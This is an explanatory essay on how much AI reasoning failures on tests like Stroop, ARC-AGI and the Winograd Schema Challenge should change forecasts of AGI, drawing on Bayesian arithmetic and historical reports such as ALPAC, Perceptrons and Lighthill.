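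Patel and colleagues argue that the weakness is built into the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In their view, a transformer can give a goal more weight but has no separate mechanism that firmly suppresses a habit, and AGI will require one. Patel was more cautious in an interview for *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026). He said that the Stroop test "is not a test of thinking or higher-order reasoning", and that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data. He expects such training to fix only this task, not to give models general self-control.

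*CogBattery* (2026) provides some evidence on whether the weakness is structural by comparing people with many language models on a text version of the Stroop test. Mismatched words lowered people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and the models' from 92.6% to 55.5%. But in models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the extra interference compared with people was only about nine percentage points, and it appeared in only four of the nine models. These larger models are also transformers, so the transformer design can't be the whole explanation.

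de Langis (2026) reached a conclusion between the two. In most cases, language models had more working memory than people typically do, but this did not go with better performance on tasks that require control over attention. Reasoning models often failed to make up for that fully, though they might in future.

GPT-5 can also avoid mistakes entirely by writing a program that reads the colors. Patel says this defeats the purpose of the test, just as it would if a person blurred their vision to avoid reading the words. Apple's researchers had objected to solving their puzzles with code for much the same reason.

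### Famous theorems and freelance work

The same generation of models does far harder things. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the more general conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

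Paid work is somewhere in between. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

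Performance on easy questions seems to be a poor guide to performance on the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on whole families in *Humanity's First Exam* and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, yet Fable did about twice as well on the projects. Opus 5.5 was 20 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the easy questions and level with it on the projects. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model can do worse on easy questions and still do better on the projects.

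In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a quick and certain way to check the answer, as with a proof in Lean or a program that has to pass tests. One likely reason for the chasm is that developers can train a model on millions of verifiable tasks with automatic feedback. That is harder to do for a marketing plan, where the client may not know what they want until they see it.

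Models still fall short on open-ended work, but the Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that they are improving at it quickly. People judge its projects, which often have no single right answer, and the top score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months.

This reply refutes the idea that open-ended work is a permanent barrier, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan don't claim that it is. They expect AI to keep improving fast and people and organizations to adapt more slowly. The chasm they describe can also widen while AI improves at both verifiable and open-ended tasks, if it improves faster at the verifiable ones. It is hard to say whether that happened in 2026, because there is no common scale for comparing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with finishing another 39% of freelance projects.

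According to Kelly and colleagues, a 2026 study of AI agents that Kapoor and Narayanan also helped write found that consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. This is a different gap, and it may matter more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. The distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks also doesn't explain every remaining failure, since the number of mugs without steam is easy to verify.

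### Which definition of AGI does each failure count against?

Persistent failures count most heavily against AGI under the ARC Prize Foundation's definition, because a single missing skill would rule it out. The roughly 11 prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra hasn't solved might reveal such a gap, but someone would first have to show that people find those exact prompts easy and that the model can't learn to solve them. Its success on very similar prompts suggests that it probably can.

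Marcus's standard requires the reliability of a machine, so inconsistency from one try to the next counts against a model. Every model in *Humanity's First Exam* falls short of that reliability. Sudden drops in accuracy on harder problems also count against a model that has to work alone, but much less against one that can run code.

A perception failure counts against a claim to have met OpenAI's definition of AGI only to the extent that valuable work depends on the visual skills models lack. Reading a crowded chart or a building plan requires those skills, but a great deal of office work doesn't. The freelance score is much better evidence than any puzzle of whether a system meets the definition. A system that matches professionals on 41.3% of projects does not yet outperform people at most of that work. The score is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AGI has arrived by OpenAI's definition.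 It is only weak evidence of reasoning failures, because the score alone doesn't show whether the other projects failed through poor reasoning, perception or taste.

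## How much should a reasoning failure change a forecast of AGI?

A newly published reasoning failure should usually change a forecast of AGI by only a few percentage points. Researchers look for tests that models fail, so they would probably have found one whether or not AGI was near. How much progress developers make on the problem over the next year or two can justify a much bigger change.

### Bayes' rule

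Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probability of a claim in light of new evidence. It uses three numbers: how likely the claim seemed beforehand (the prior), how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the evidence is about equally likely either way, the probability hardly changes, however striking the evidence looks.

For a claim H and evidence E, the rule is:

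P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H | E) means the probability of H given E.

Suppose a forecaster gives a prior of 40% to H, the hypothesis that the present kind of model leads to AGI, as OpenAI defines it, within ten years. (All the probabilities here are illustrative.) Researchers then publish a new test that every leading model fails. Because the researchers were looking for such a test, the forecaster thinks a failure was 80% likely if H is true and 95% likely if H is false.

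0.80 × 0.40 / (0.80 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.60) = 0.32 / 0.89 ≈ 0.36

In 1,000 situations like this, models would fail the test in 890, and H would be true in 320 of those, so a failure lowers the forecaster's confidence in H from 40% to 36%.

The forecast of AGI itself should fall by even less, because some other kind of system might reach AGI. If the forecaster gives that a 20% chance when H is false, the probability of AGI within ten years drops from 52% to 49%.

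Now suppose developers spend a year on the test. The forecaster thinks they had a 90% chance of solving it if H is true and a 50% chance otherwise. Starting again from 40%, their confidence rises to 55% if the test falls and drops to 12% if it doesn't. (Somebody who had already moved down to 36% would end up at about 50% or 10%.)

The possible gain and loss, weighted by their probabilities, have to balance. This forecaster gives models a 66% chance of beating the test, which would raise the forecast to 55%, and a 34% chance of not beating it, which would lower the forecast to 12%. The weighted average is about 40%, their starting forecast. So anyone who plans to become more confident when models beat a test has to accept becoming less confident when they don't. Likewise, a skeptic who counts every failure against language models but no later success in their favor is making an arithmetic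 error.

### Tests that models are meant to fail

Some researchers build a test entirely from questions that a particular model got wrong, an extreme case of selection that Bowman (2021) describes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. Researchers can give any model that makes mistakes a score of zero this way, and similar models will do badly too. Bowman points out that a careful person could get a zero the same way, because people disagree about the right answer to many language questions. Neither score would show how able the model or the person was.

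Most benchmarks are less extreme, and selection is not dishonest, because a test that every model passes does not help a researcher find weaknesses. But selection makes failure likely in advance, so the forecaster's confidence fell by only four points.

A test that nobody has tried on models beforehand is more informative. An exam written for people, or a sample of ordinary paid work, comes close to this. If models had a 30% chance of failing such a test under H and a 60% chance otherwise, a failure would lower confidence in H from 40% to 25%.

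A forecaster can also easily count the same weakness several times. Ten independent failures, each as informative as the one in the example, would lower confidence from 40% to 11%. But if ten studies all found that models lose their place in long lists, someone who had read the first would have expected the rest, and confidence should fall only to about 36%. Marcus defended Apple's study partly by saying that dozens of earlier papers pointed the same way. Those papers make a strong case only if they found different problems, or if the same problem kept appearing in models that should have overcome it.

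Outdated results also mislead readers. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding misleading sentences to a reading test could fool leading systems but not people. According to Bowman, the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. A 2019 system scored 69 on the same altered test, making about half as many errors, yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model newer than summer 2019.

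### Would this have worked for ARC-AGI-1?

A forecaster who applied the one-year figures to ARC-AGI-1 would have gone badly wrong. No system solved the test from 2019 until OpenAI's o3 did in December 2024. If each year without a solution cuts the odds of H to a fifth, four such years lower a forecaster's probability of H from 40% to about 0.1%.

One mistake was to count the several years when few people tried to solve ARC-AGI-1. The lack of a solution in those years showed little about what people could have done. A year without a solution counts as evidence only if capable developers spend it working on the problem.

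The other difficulty is defining "the present kind of model". Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary of the test's history, in which GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. Those models answered at once, whereas o3 wrote out long chains of reasoning first. Four years of failure were a good reason to doubt H if H in 2020 meant that bigger models of GPT-3's kind would lead to AGI, but a poor reason if H also covered language models with reasoning added. Forecasters should decide beforehand how a model can change and still count as the same kind. Otherwise an optimist can count every new technique as more of the same, and a skeptic can count it as proof that the old approach failed.

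### Predictions and training

The weight a forecaster should give to a failure or a later success also depends on who expected it and what developers did about it. The table gives illustrative figures for a forecaster who starts at 40% in each case.

| What happens | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | New confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fail a test built to make them fail | 80% | 95% | 36% |
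| Models fail where a skeptical theory predicted it and supporters of H mostly expected success | 40% | 95% | 22% |
| The test falls within a year | 90% | 50% | 55% |
| The test survives a year of work | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| The test falls after developers train on similar tasks | 98% | 85% | 43% |
| The test survives even that training | 2% | 15% | 8% |

A failure is stronger evidence for a theory that predicted it, provided the other side expected something different. Any theory would predict that language models will make mistakes. A specific prediction also counts more heavily against a theory when it turns out to be wrong. If models had passed the test in the second row, confidence in H would have risen to 89%.

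Those figures are based on the assumption that H can be false only if the theory is true. But the present approach could also stall because it becomes too expensive or because training data runs out. Suppose the theory accounts for half of the probability that H is false, and in the other half models are no more likely to fail than if H were true. Then a failure lowers confidence in H to 28% and a success raises it to 55%.

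The ARC Prize Foundation predicted that people would keep needing fewer actions than AI systems to solve an unfamiliar game. Within months, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people did. This should change a forecast of AGI more than the near-perfect score alone, because the foundation had explained its prediction in advance.

A success is weaker evidence of progress toward AGI when the model was trained on similar tasks. A developer with enough examples can often solve a narrow kind of puzzle whether or not its approach leads to AGI, so solving it raises confidence by only three points. But if the model still fails after that training, the approach is probably flawed.

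Outsiders often don't know what a model was trained on. In that case, a reasonable forecaster's estimate after a success would be between 43% and 55%, depending on how likely they think targeted training is.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A single success shows that a model can solve a problem under at least one setup, whereas a failure shows only that the researchers' prompt, token budget and harness didn't bring the ability out. Another setup might, as the harness dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed.

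Psychologists distinguish between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the answers may still fail an exam because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers apply this distinction generously to people but rarely to language models. They describe three ways a model can fail at something it is able to do.

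A model may fail a reasoning task because the task also requires an unrelated skill. In one experiment, people did better than language models at grammar in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. Models can complete patterns of letters in the normal alphabet, but do worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet. Critics attributed this to a lack of general reasoning, and defenders replied that the shuffled version also requires counting, which the models were bad at.

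A model may fail at a reasoning task because it doesn't have enough computation. In one example from Millière and Rathkopf, an experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars by naming what was too big. It preferred "jars" after a few internal steps, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when given more steps.

The third possibility is interference. Researchers trained small networks to do arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The networks learned a general method but still got new problems wrong, because answers they had memorized earlier interfered with it. With further training, the memorized answers disappeared and the method worked.

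This reasoning can excuse any failure if people use it carelessly. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly requires the proposed explanation to be better than the explanation that the model lacks the ability. Researchers can test this by removing the supposed obstacle. When OpenAI let its model keep its reasoning between moves on ARC-AGI-3, the score nearly tripled, so the obstacle was a good explanation for the low score. With the Tower of Hanoi, researchers removed the need for one long answer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at about eight disks, which makes answer length a poor explanation for that failure.

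People also tend to compare models with an idealized human. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this tendency, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". For example, people may decide that a model doesn't know a language because of a grammatical slip they would excuse in a person. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people got 90.8% of the easy questions right, and nobody concluded from their mistakes that they couldn't reason.

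Forecasters have a further reason to treat successes and failures differently. Bowman notes that developers deliberately reproduce successes in the next generation of models and try not to reproduce failures. A success in 2026 is therefore a fair guide to what models will do in 2028, and a much better one than a failure.

### Why a success may prove less than it seems

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single test result, pass or fail, doesn't prove whether a model has an ability. A model that passes may have done something other than what the test was supposed to measure, like a student who cheats on an exam.

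Contamination is the simplest case, and narrow training is harder to detect. When Chollet announced o3's result on ARC-AGI-1, he disclosed that OpenAI had trained the system on the test's public training tasks. This wasn't cheating, since those tasks exist for practice, but it means the test's format was already familiar to o3.

Keeping the test questions secret doesn't solve this. Chollet and colleagues explain that a model can "overfit" to a test it has never seen if the public and private tasks are too similar, because it learns the habits of the people who wrote them. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private questions were no less saturated than public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

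Scores in ARC Prize's *Results* show how poorly some successes carry over.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

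Judged only by its scores on the grid puzzles, Inkling 2 Small would have looked like a breakthrough in general reasoning, but it could do almost nothing in the games. The most capable models do well on all three tests, so either their abilities transfer better or they had more practice with games. We can only find out which by testing them on new kinds of task.

A weaker form of the asymmetry still holds. A success proves that the system can do tasks very much like those in the test, but only further tests can show that the ability is general.

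### Marcus and thirty years of similar failures

Marcus bases his case on the same kind of failure appearing in very different systems since the 1990s, so it doesn't depend on Apple's study or any other single example.

In an experiment Marcus described to Communications of the ACM, he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could repeat even numbers they hadn't seen before, but failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 in the last place. A person would have seen at once that the task was to copy. Marcus concluded that networks are good at filling in gaps between their examples and bad at going beyond them. In his words, "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

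Marcus made this argument again in 2001, 2018 and 2022, before the models that were supposed to refute it existed. A theory that keeps predicting where new systems will fail deserves more credit than a list of failures compiled afterwards. Marcus answers the objection that people fail too by writing that they often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a machine with gigabytes of it. This is less convincing than it sounds, because space to store a model doesn't give it a reliable way to keep track of 255 moves.

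Scott Alexander raises two older objections in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He doubts that silly mistakes prove that a model lacks some special component for understanding the world. He thinks people don't have one either, only messy habits of thought that come close to it when they work well. For comparison, he asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions for GPT. Children also outgrow mistakes like these without any redesign of their brains.

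The other objection came from Dwarkesh Patel, who asked Chollet on the Dwarkesh Podcast why a model has to work outside its training data if that data covers everything. For a fixed set of jobs, it might not have to. But jobs change, and a system that needs a million examples before it can cope with a new regulation isn't very general.

GPT-6 Astra was the hardest test yet for Marcus's view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus calls the model impressive and finds it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays. He had long argued for such models, but he had also doubted that language models could build them on their own. In the runs that produced its official scores, Astra had no code interpreter and wrote the symbols itself, in its notes. This supports his argument for symbolic models but is evidence against his doubts about language models.

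He now says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. He also points to a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks. As far as he knew in September 2026, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The bet is a fair test of his theory. His claim about the architecture would be very hard to defend if language models completed most of those tasks without special training for them, or stayed accurate on long problems unlike anything in their training data.

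### Chollet and the next easy test

In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent any more tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". One carefully chosen failure may show little, but by this criterion, AGI has not arrived as long as people can still invent such tasks.

ARC Prize describes its work as a loop in which it builds a test, waits for AI to improve, and builds a harder one until the gap between humans and AI has closed. Progress can then be measured by how much effort the next test takes to build and how long it lasts before models solve it. By that measure, the gap has shrunk quickly. Test designers could make this easier to judge by publishing how many candidate tasks they threw away because models could already do them.

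Chollet has also changed his mind when the evidence changed, which makes the criterion more credible. In August 2024, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that language models' apparent progress in their weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes. Four months later, he wrote in response to o3 that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after GPT-6 Astra, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his AGI forecast forward.

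One problem with the criterion is that "easy for regular humans" is vague. The average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, and the figure is lower, about 53%, for the tasks behind the leaderboard.

The criterion is also one-sided. An AI could easily write endless tests that are simple for AI and hopeless for people, such as reciting a thousand digits after one reading, but nobody would say that people therefore lack general intelligence. Likewise, people might keep finding odd weaknesses in AI forever, even after it had taken over most jobs.

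ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, which suggests that its usual kind of test is getting harder to make. Ordinary people don't find either of those easy. If most people also fail the next test, an AI's failure on it won't show a gap between AI and ordinary people in Chollet's sense.

Two results would count against using this gap to measure progress. AI might do most paid work well while researchers could still easily find simple tasks that it fails, or researchers might run out of such tasks while AI still couldn't hold down an ordinary job. In either case, the gap would not measure what most people want to know.

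Forecasts should also be kept separate from claims about the present. A 2025 discussion, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, held that solving the test doesn't make a system AGI, but failing it means the system isn't AGI. Under the foundation's definition, that is roughly right if the test gave the system a fair chance. o3's low score settled whether it was AGI in 2025 but was almost no help in predicting progress in 2026.

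### Trusting the trend

The last position relies on the track record rather than a theory of intelligence. Developers have overcome a great many of the failures that researchers have announced. Bowman gives an early example. BERT, a language model from 2018, did slightly worse than chance on a common-sense test called the Winograd Schema Challenge when it had few examples to learn from. DeBERTa, a later model with a very similar design, reached 96%. Models have also beaten all three ARC-AGI tests, each faster than the one before. Someone who had bet that every announced failure would be overcome would have done well, so critics who say that a new failure is different should explain why.

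Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks released within the past two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference was not statistically significant. If age alone caused saturation, far more of the older benchmarks should have been saturated.

This isn't strong evidence against the trend either. A benchmark can be unsaturated because the best models' scores still differ, even if all of them beat people. The study, from February 2026, also gave ARC-AGI as an example of a benchmark that had resisted saturation. By November, ten entries in ARC Prize's results had the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%.

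Selection may also bias the evidence on this side. Akhtar and colleagues drew many of their benchmarks from AI companies' own reports, and companies have little reason to keep reporting a test on which they make no progress. People also remember the barriers that AI overcame, because a company announced each success.

The deeper weakness is that nobody knows why the gaps closed. Turing Post's *We Don't Know What They Know* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization". Without one, a forecaster can't tell whether the next failure will disappear as earlier ones did. The lack of a theory is also a problem for Marcus, because it is hard to show that an architecture can never generalize without knowing how it generalizes now.

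A failure that persisted through two or three generations of models, despite serious, well-funded attempts to fix it, would count against the trend. So would a series of tests that each took longer to solve than the last, or fixes that worked only on the tasks developers had trained on. So far, later ARC-AGI tests have been solved faster than earlier ones, and the evidence is mixed on how far the fixes carry over to tasks developers hadn't trained on.

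All three positions can be partly right. Individual gaps can keep closing while researchers keep finding new ones, many of which could involve unfamiliar problems, as Marcus expects. The trend is the best guide to whether a particular failure will last. It is a worse guide to AGI, because a system that overcame every failure on existing benchmarks might still lack abilities that nobody has managed to test.

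### Questions to ask about a new failure

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the researchers set out to trick it or a similar model. A forecaster needs to ask a few more things:

1. Did anyone predict this failure, and did people with a different view expect the model to succeed?
2. How well do ordinary people do with the same instructions, practice, time and memory?
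3. Does the failure remain when the model gets a bigger token budget, better memory or the ability to run code?
4. Is this a new weakness, or another example of one that the forecast already takes into account?
5. Does the failure matter for the definition of AGI in the forecast?
6. Have capable developers tried to fix it, and for how long?
7. If they succeeded, does the improvement carry over to tasks they didn't train on?

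Researchers can answer most of these questions when they publish. Answering the last two usually means waiting for at least one more generation of models, so a forecaster should write down in advance how much each possible outcome would change the forecast.

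## When have reports of failure cooled claims about AI?

A 1966 report on machine translation, a 1969 book on an early kind of neural network and a 1973 report on British AI have a reputation for ending lines of research. In each case, funders had begun to doubt the work before the publication came out, so it is hard to tell how much effect its findings had. By contrast, a 2012 language test and a 2022 article about the limits of neural networks did not slow the field.

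### Machine translation in 1966

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated simple Russian sentences into readable English. Over the next decade, US government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. In October 1963, the director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked for independent advice on the field. The resulting committee was known as ALPAC.

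ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine could turn a general scientific text into useful English without a human editor, and that none was likely to soon. One system translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". Another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses the same word for a cell and a cage. A human translator picks the right meaning by knowing what the text is about. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, called this problem a "semantic barrier" and thought that machines would have to understand a text to get past it.

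Readers of unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower and understood 29% less than readers of human translations. Editing helped, but the Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 words and took 109 days on average. A government bureau that used human translators charged $16 and promised 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force counted Russian words and the bureau English ones, but that can't explain such a large price gap. The bureau had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in an average month.

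Hutchins (1996) credits the ALPAC report with ending substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years, and says researchers kept quiet about their interest in it for a long time. But he also thinks people exaggerate the report's effect. Before the report, projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended in 1962, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. A project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Hutchins (2014) adds that sponsors were already worried about the lack of progress by 1964.

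Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor but thinks ALPAC was unfair to compare the 1954 samples with less readable ones from ten years later. IBM and Georgetown had built the 1954 system for a small set of sentences, whereas the later systems had to translate whatever text they were given. ALPAC's main finding lasted, however, and in 1975 Locke wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers still could not predict meaning.

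The committee had wanted some research on computers and language to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, partly because officials feared that readers of the report would cut that funding too.

### *Perceptrons* and the networks it didn't cover

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify images from examples. The US Navy's research office paid for it, and The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a more modest demonstration, in which a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right and was correct in 97 of 100 trials.

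A perceptron has a grid of light sensors, a layer of units that each receive signals from some of the sensors, and an output unit. The output unit multiplies each of the units' signals by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes only these weights. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights solves a task, training will find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT looked for tasks that no set of weights can solve, and published their findings in *Perceptrons* in 1969.

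The simplest such task has two inputs, and the output unit should fire when exactly one of them is on. Logicians call this "exclusive or". If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, they have to meet four conditions:

- With neither input on, the unit stays silent, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only one input on, it fires, so *a* > *t*.
- With only the other on, it also fires, so *b* > *t*.
- With both on, it stays silent, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

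If *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. Because *t* isn't negative, the sum is also greater than *t*. This contradicts the last condition, so there are no suitable weights for training to find.

The same problem appears in tasks that look more like vision, such as telling whether a drawing is all one piece. Suppose a drawing has three long horizontal bars, one above another, and at each end a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go the same way, one bar is left loose, so the drawing is in one piece only when one link goes up and the other goes down.

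Suppose each unit covers a small area, so none covers both ends. When both links go up, the total must be at or below the threshold. Moving only the left link down joins the pieces, so it must raise the total above the threshold, and so must moving only the right link down. If both links move down, the two increases add up, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of lit sensors is odd or even only if at least one of its units is connected to every sensor. Rosenblatt's first machine had 400 sensors, and no unit was connected to more than 40. A short program on an ordinary computer can do both tasks.

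These proofs are still valid but cover only networks with one layer of trainable weights. Adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output lets a network compute exclusive or. In the table, each input adds 1 to the total, and the threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and subtracts 2 from the total.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total | Does the output unit fire? |
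|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | Off | 0 | No |
| One on | Off | 1 | Yes |
| Both on | On | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | No |

Researchers knew this in the early 1960s, but they had no good way to train such a network. When the output was wrong, they couldn't tell how much each hidden unit had contributed to the error. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with hidden units, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called explaining or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

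In the 1980s, researchers rejected Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer networks by training them with backpropagation, which works backward from an error to calculate how to change every weight. Today's language models learn this way. Minsky and Papert were right to doubt that Rosenblatt's theorem would carry over to multilayer networks, since backpropagation has no general guarantee like his, but these networks proved useful without one.

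David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied to Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* in 1970. He wrote that people, like perceptrons, can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. Defenders of reasoning models made a similar argument in 2025 when they pointed out that people also fail at long puzzles. Block argued more persuasively that Minsky and Papert had treated a first step as if it were the finished design.

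By the time the book came out, there was little funding left to cut. A neural-network group at the Stanford Research Institute had run out of money in 1966 and switched to robots that used symbolic AI, which is based on explicit rules. Marvin Denicoff of the Navy's research office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" 1969. The office offered grants of about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could pay hundreds of thousands or even millions and favored symbolic AI. The book's arguments may still have done some damage before 1969, because Minsky had been making them at conferences for years.

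Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* did not by themselves convince people that neural networks were a dead end. That reading of the book became official because symbolic AI had gained the funding, institutions and authority to make it so. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, the official history changed too, although the theorems were the same.

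This is convincing as an account of how a result about one kind of network became a verdict on all of them. Papert later acknowledged that AI researchers had used the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", and that there had been "some hostility" behind the work. (In an essay republished as Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert retold the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences.)

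Olazaran's 1991 thesis goes too far, though, in claiming that technical superiority can't explain how a controversy ends because superiority is itself a result of that ending. In 1969 nobody had a good way to train multilayer networks, and the people looking for one were stuck. That was a sensible reason, though not a proof, for spending money elsewhere.

The book also did little to cool claims about AI in general. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, though he denied having said it.

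### The Lighthill report in 1973

Symbolic AI soon had a damaging report of its own. Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluid dynamics, to survey the field. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, explains in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding which funding requests to grant. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill promised only a lay person's view, based on two months of reading and talking to researchers. He later billed the council for 39 days' work.

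Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but criticized the work meant to connect them. That work was mostly on building robots, and Lighthill thought it had achieved little. Lighthill also doubted that AI was a single field.

One technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten choices at every step of a proof, there are ten billion possible ten-step proofs, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill wrote that this had disappointed hopes for programs that prove theorems. The objection was a good one against blind search, but a program that can estimate which steps are promising doesn't have to try them all.

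The council published the survey with comments from four scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Donald Michie, who had led AI research at Edinburgh, defended the work there and asked for more money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, from the same department, sided with Lighthill. Bushell calls the report's impact "seismic" in *Brain boxes* (2025) and writes that British funding for basic AI research soon dried up. Olazaran notes that the cuts fell mainly on robotics.

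Historians are less sure that the findings alone were responsible. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centers, were asking for expensive American computers, and Bushell writes that the council seemed worried about the cost. The Edinburgh department was also quarreling over administration and access to equipment. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer on a report that was supposed to be independent. Agar also traces the criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. A reviewer with a different view of science might have recommended patience after seeing the same robots.

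Funding returned mostly because of competition from abroad. In October 1981 Japan announced an $850 million computer project centered on AI, and Britain responded with its own program. Roger Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a 1982 review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill hadn't changed his position, and told an interviewer in 1986 that AI had developed very much as forecast.

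### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Lighthill highly praised SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that could follow English instructions about toy blocks, but added that "One swallow does not make a summer". Winograd also wrote a sentence that later inspired a test of common sense: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know at once that "they" refers to the councilmen, and that it would refer to the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated".

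Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern turned such pairs of sentences into the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012. Because the two versions are almost identical, a program can't get both right by always choosing the noun that comes first. The designers also tried to avoid sentences a program could solve by checking which words often appear together. They hoped a machine would need to know about the world and reason with that knowledge.

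Machines did badly for several years. The best entry in a 2016 competition on similar pronoun problems scored 58%, when guessing would have scored about 45%. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 reached about 71% on the original challenge, and later that year RoBERTa reached 90% after training on a large new collection of similar sentences.

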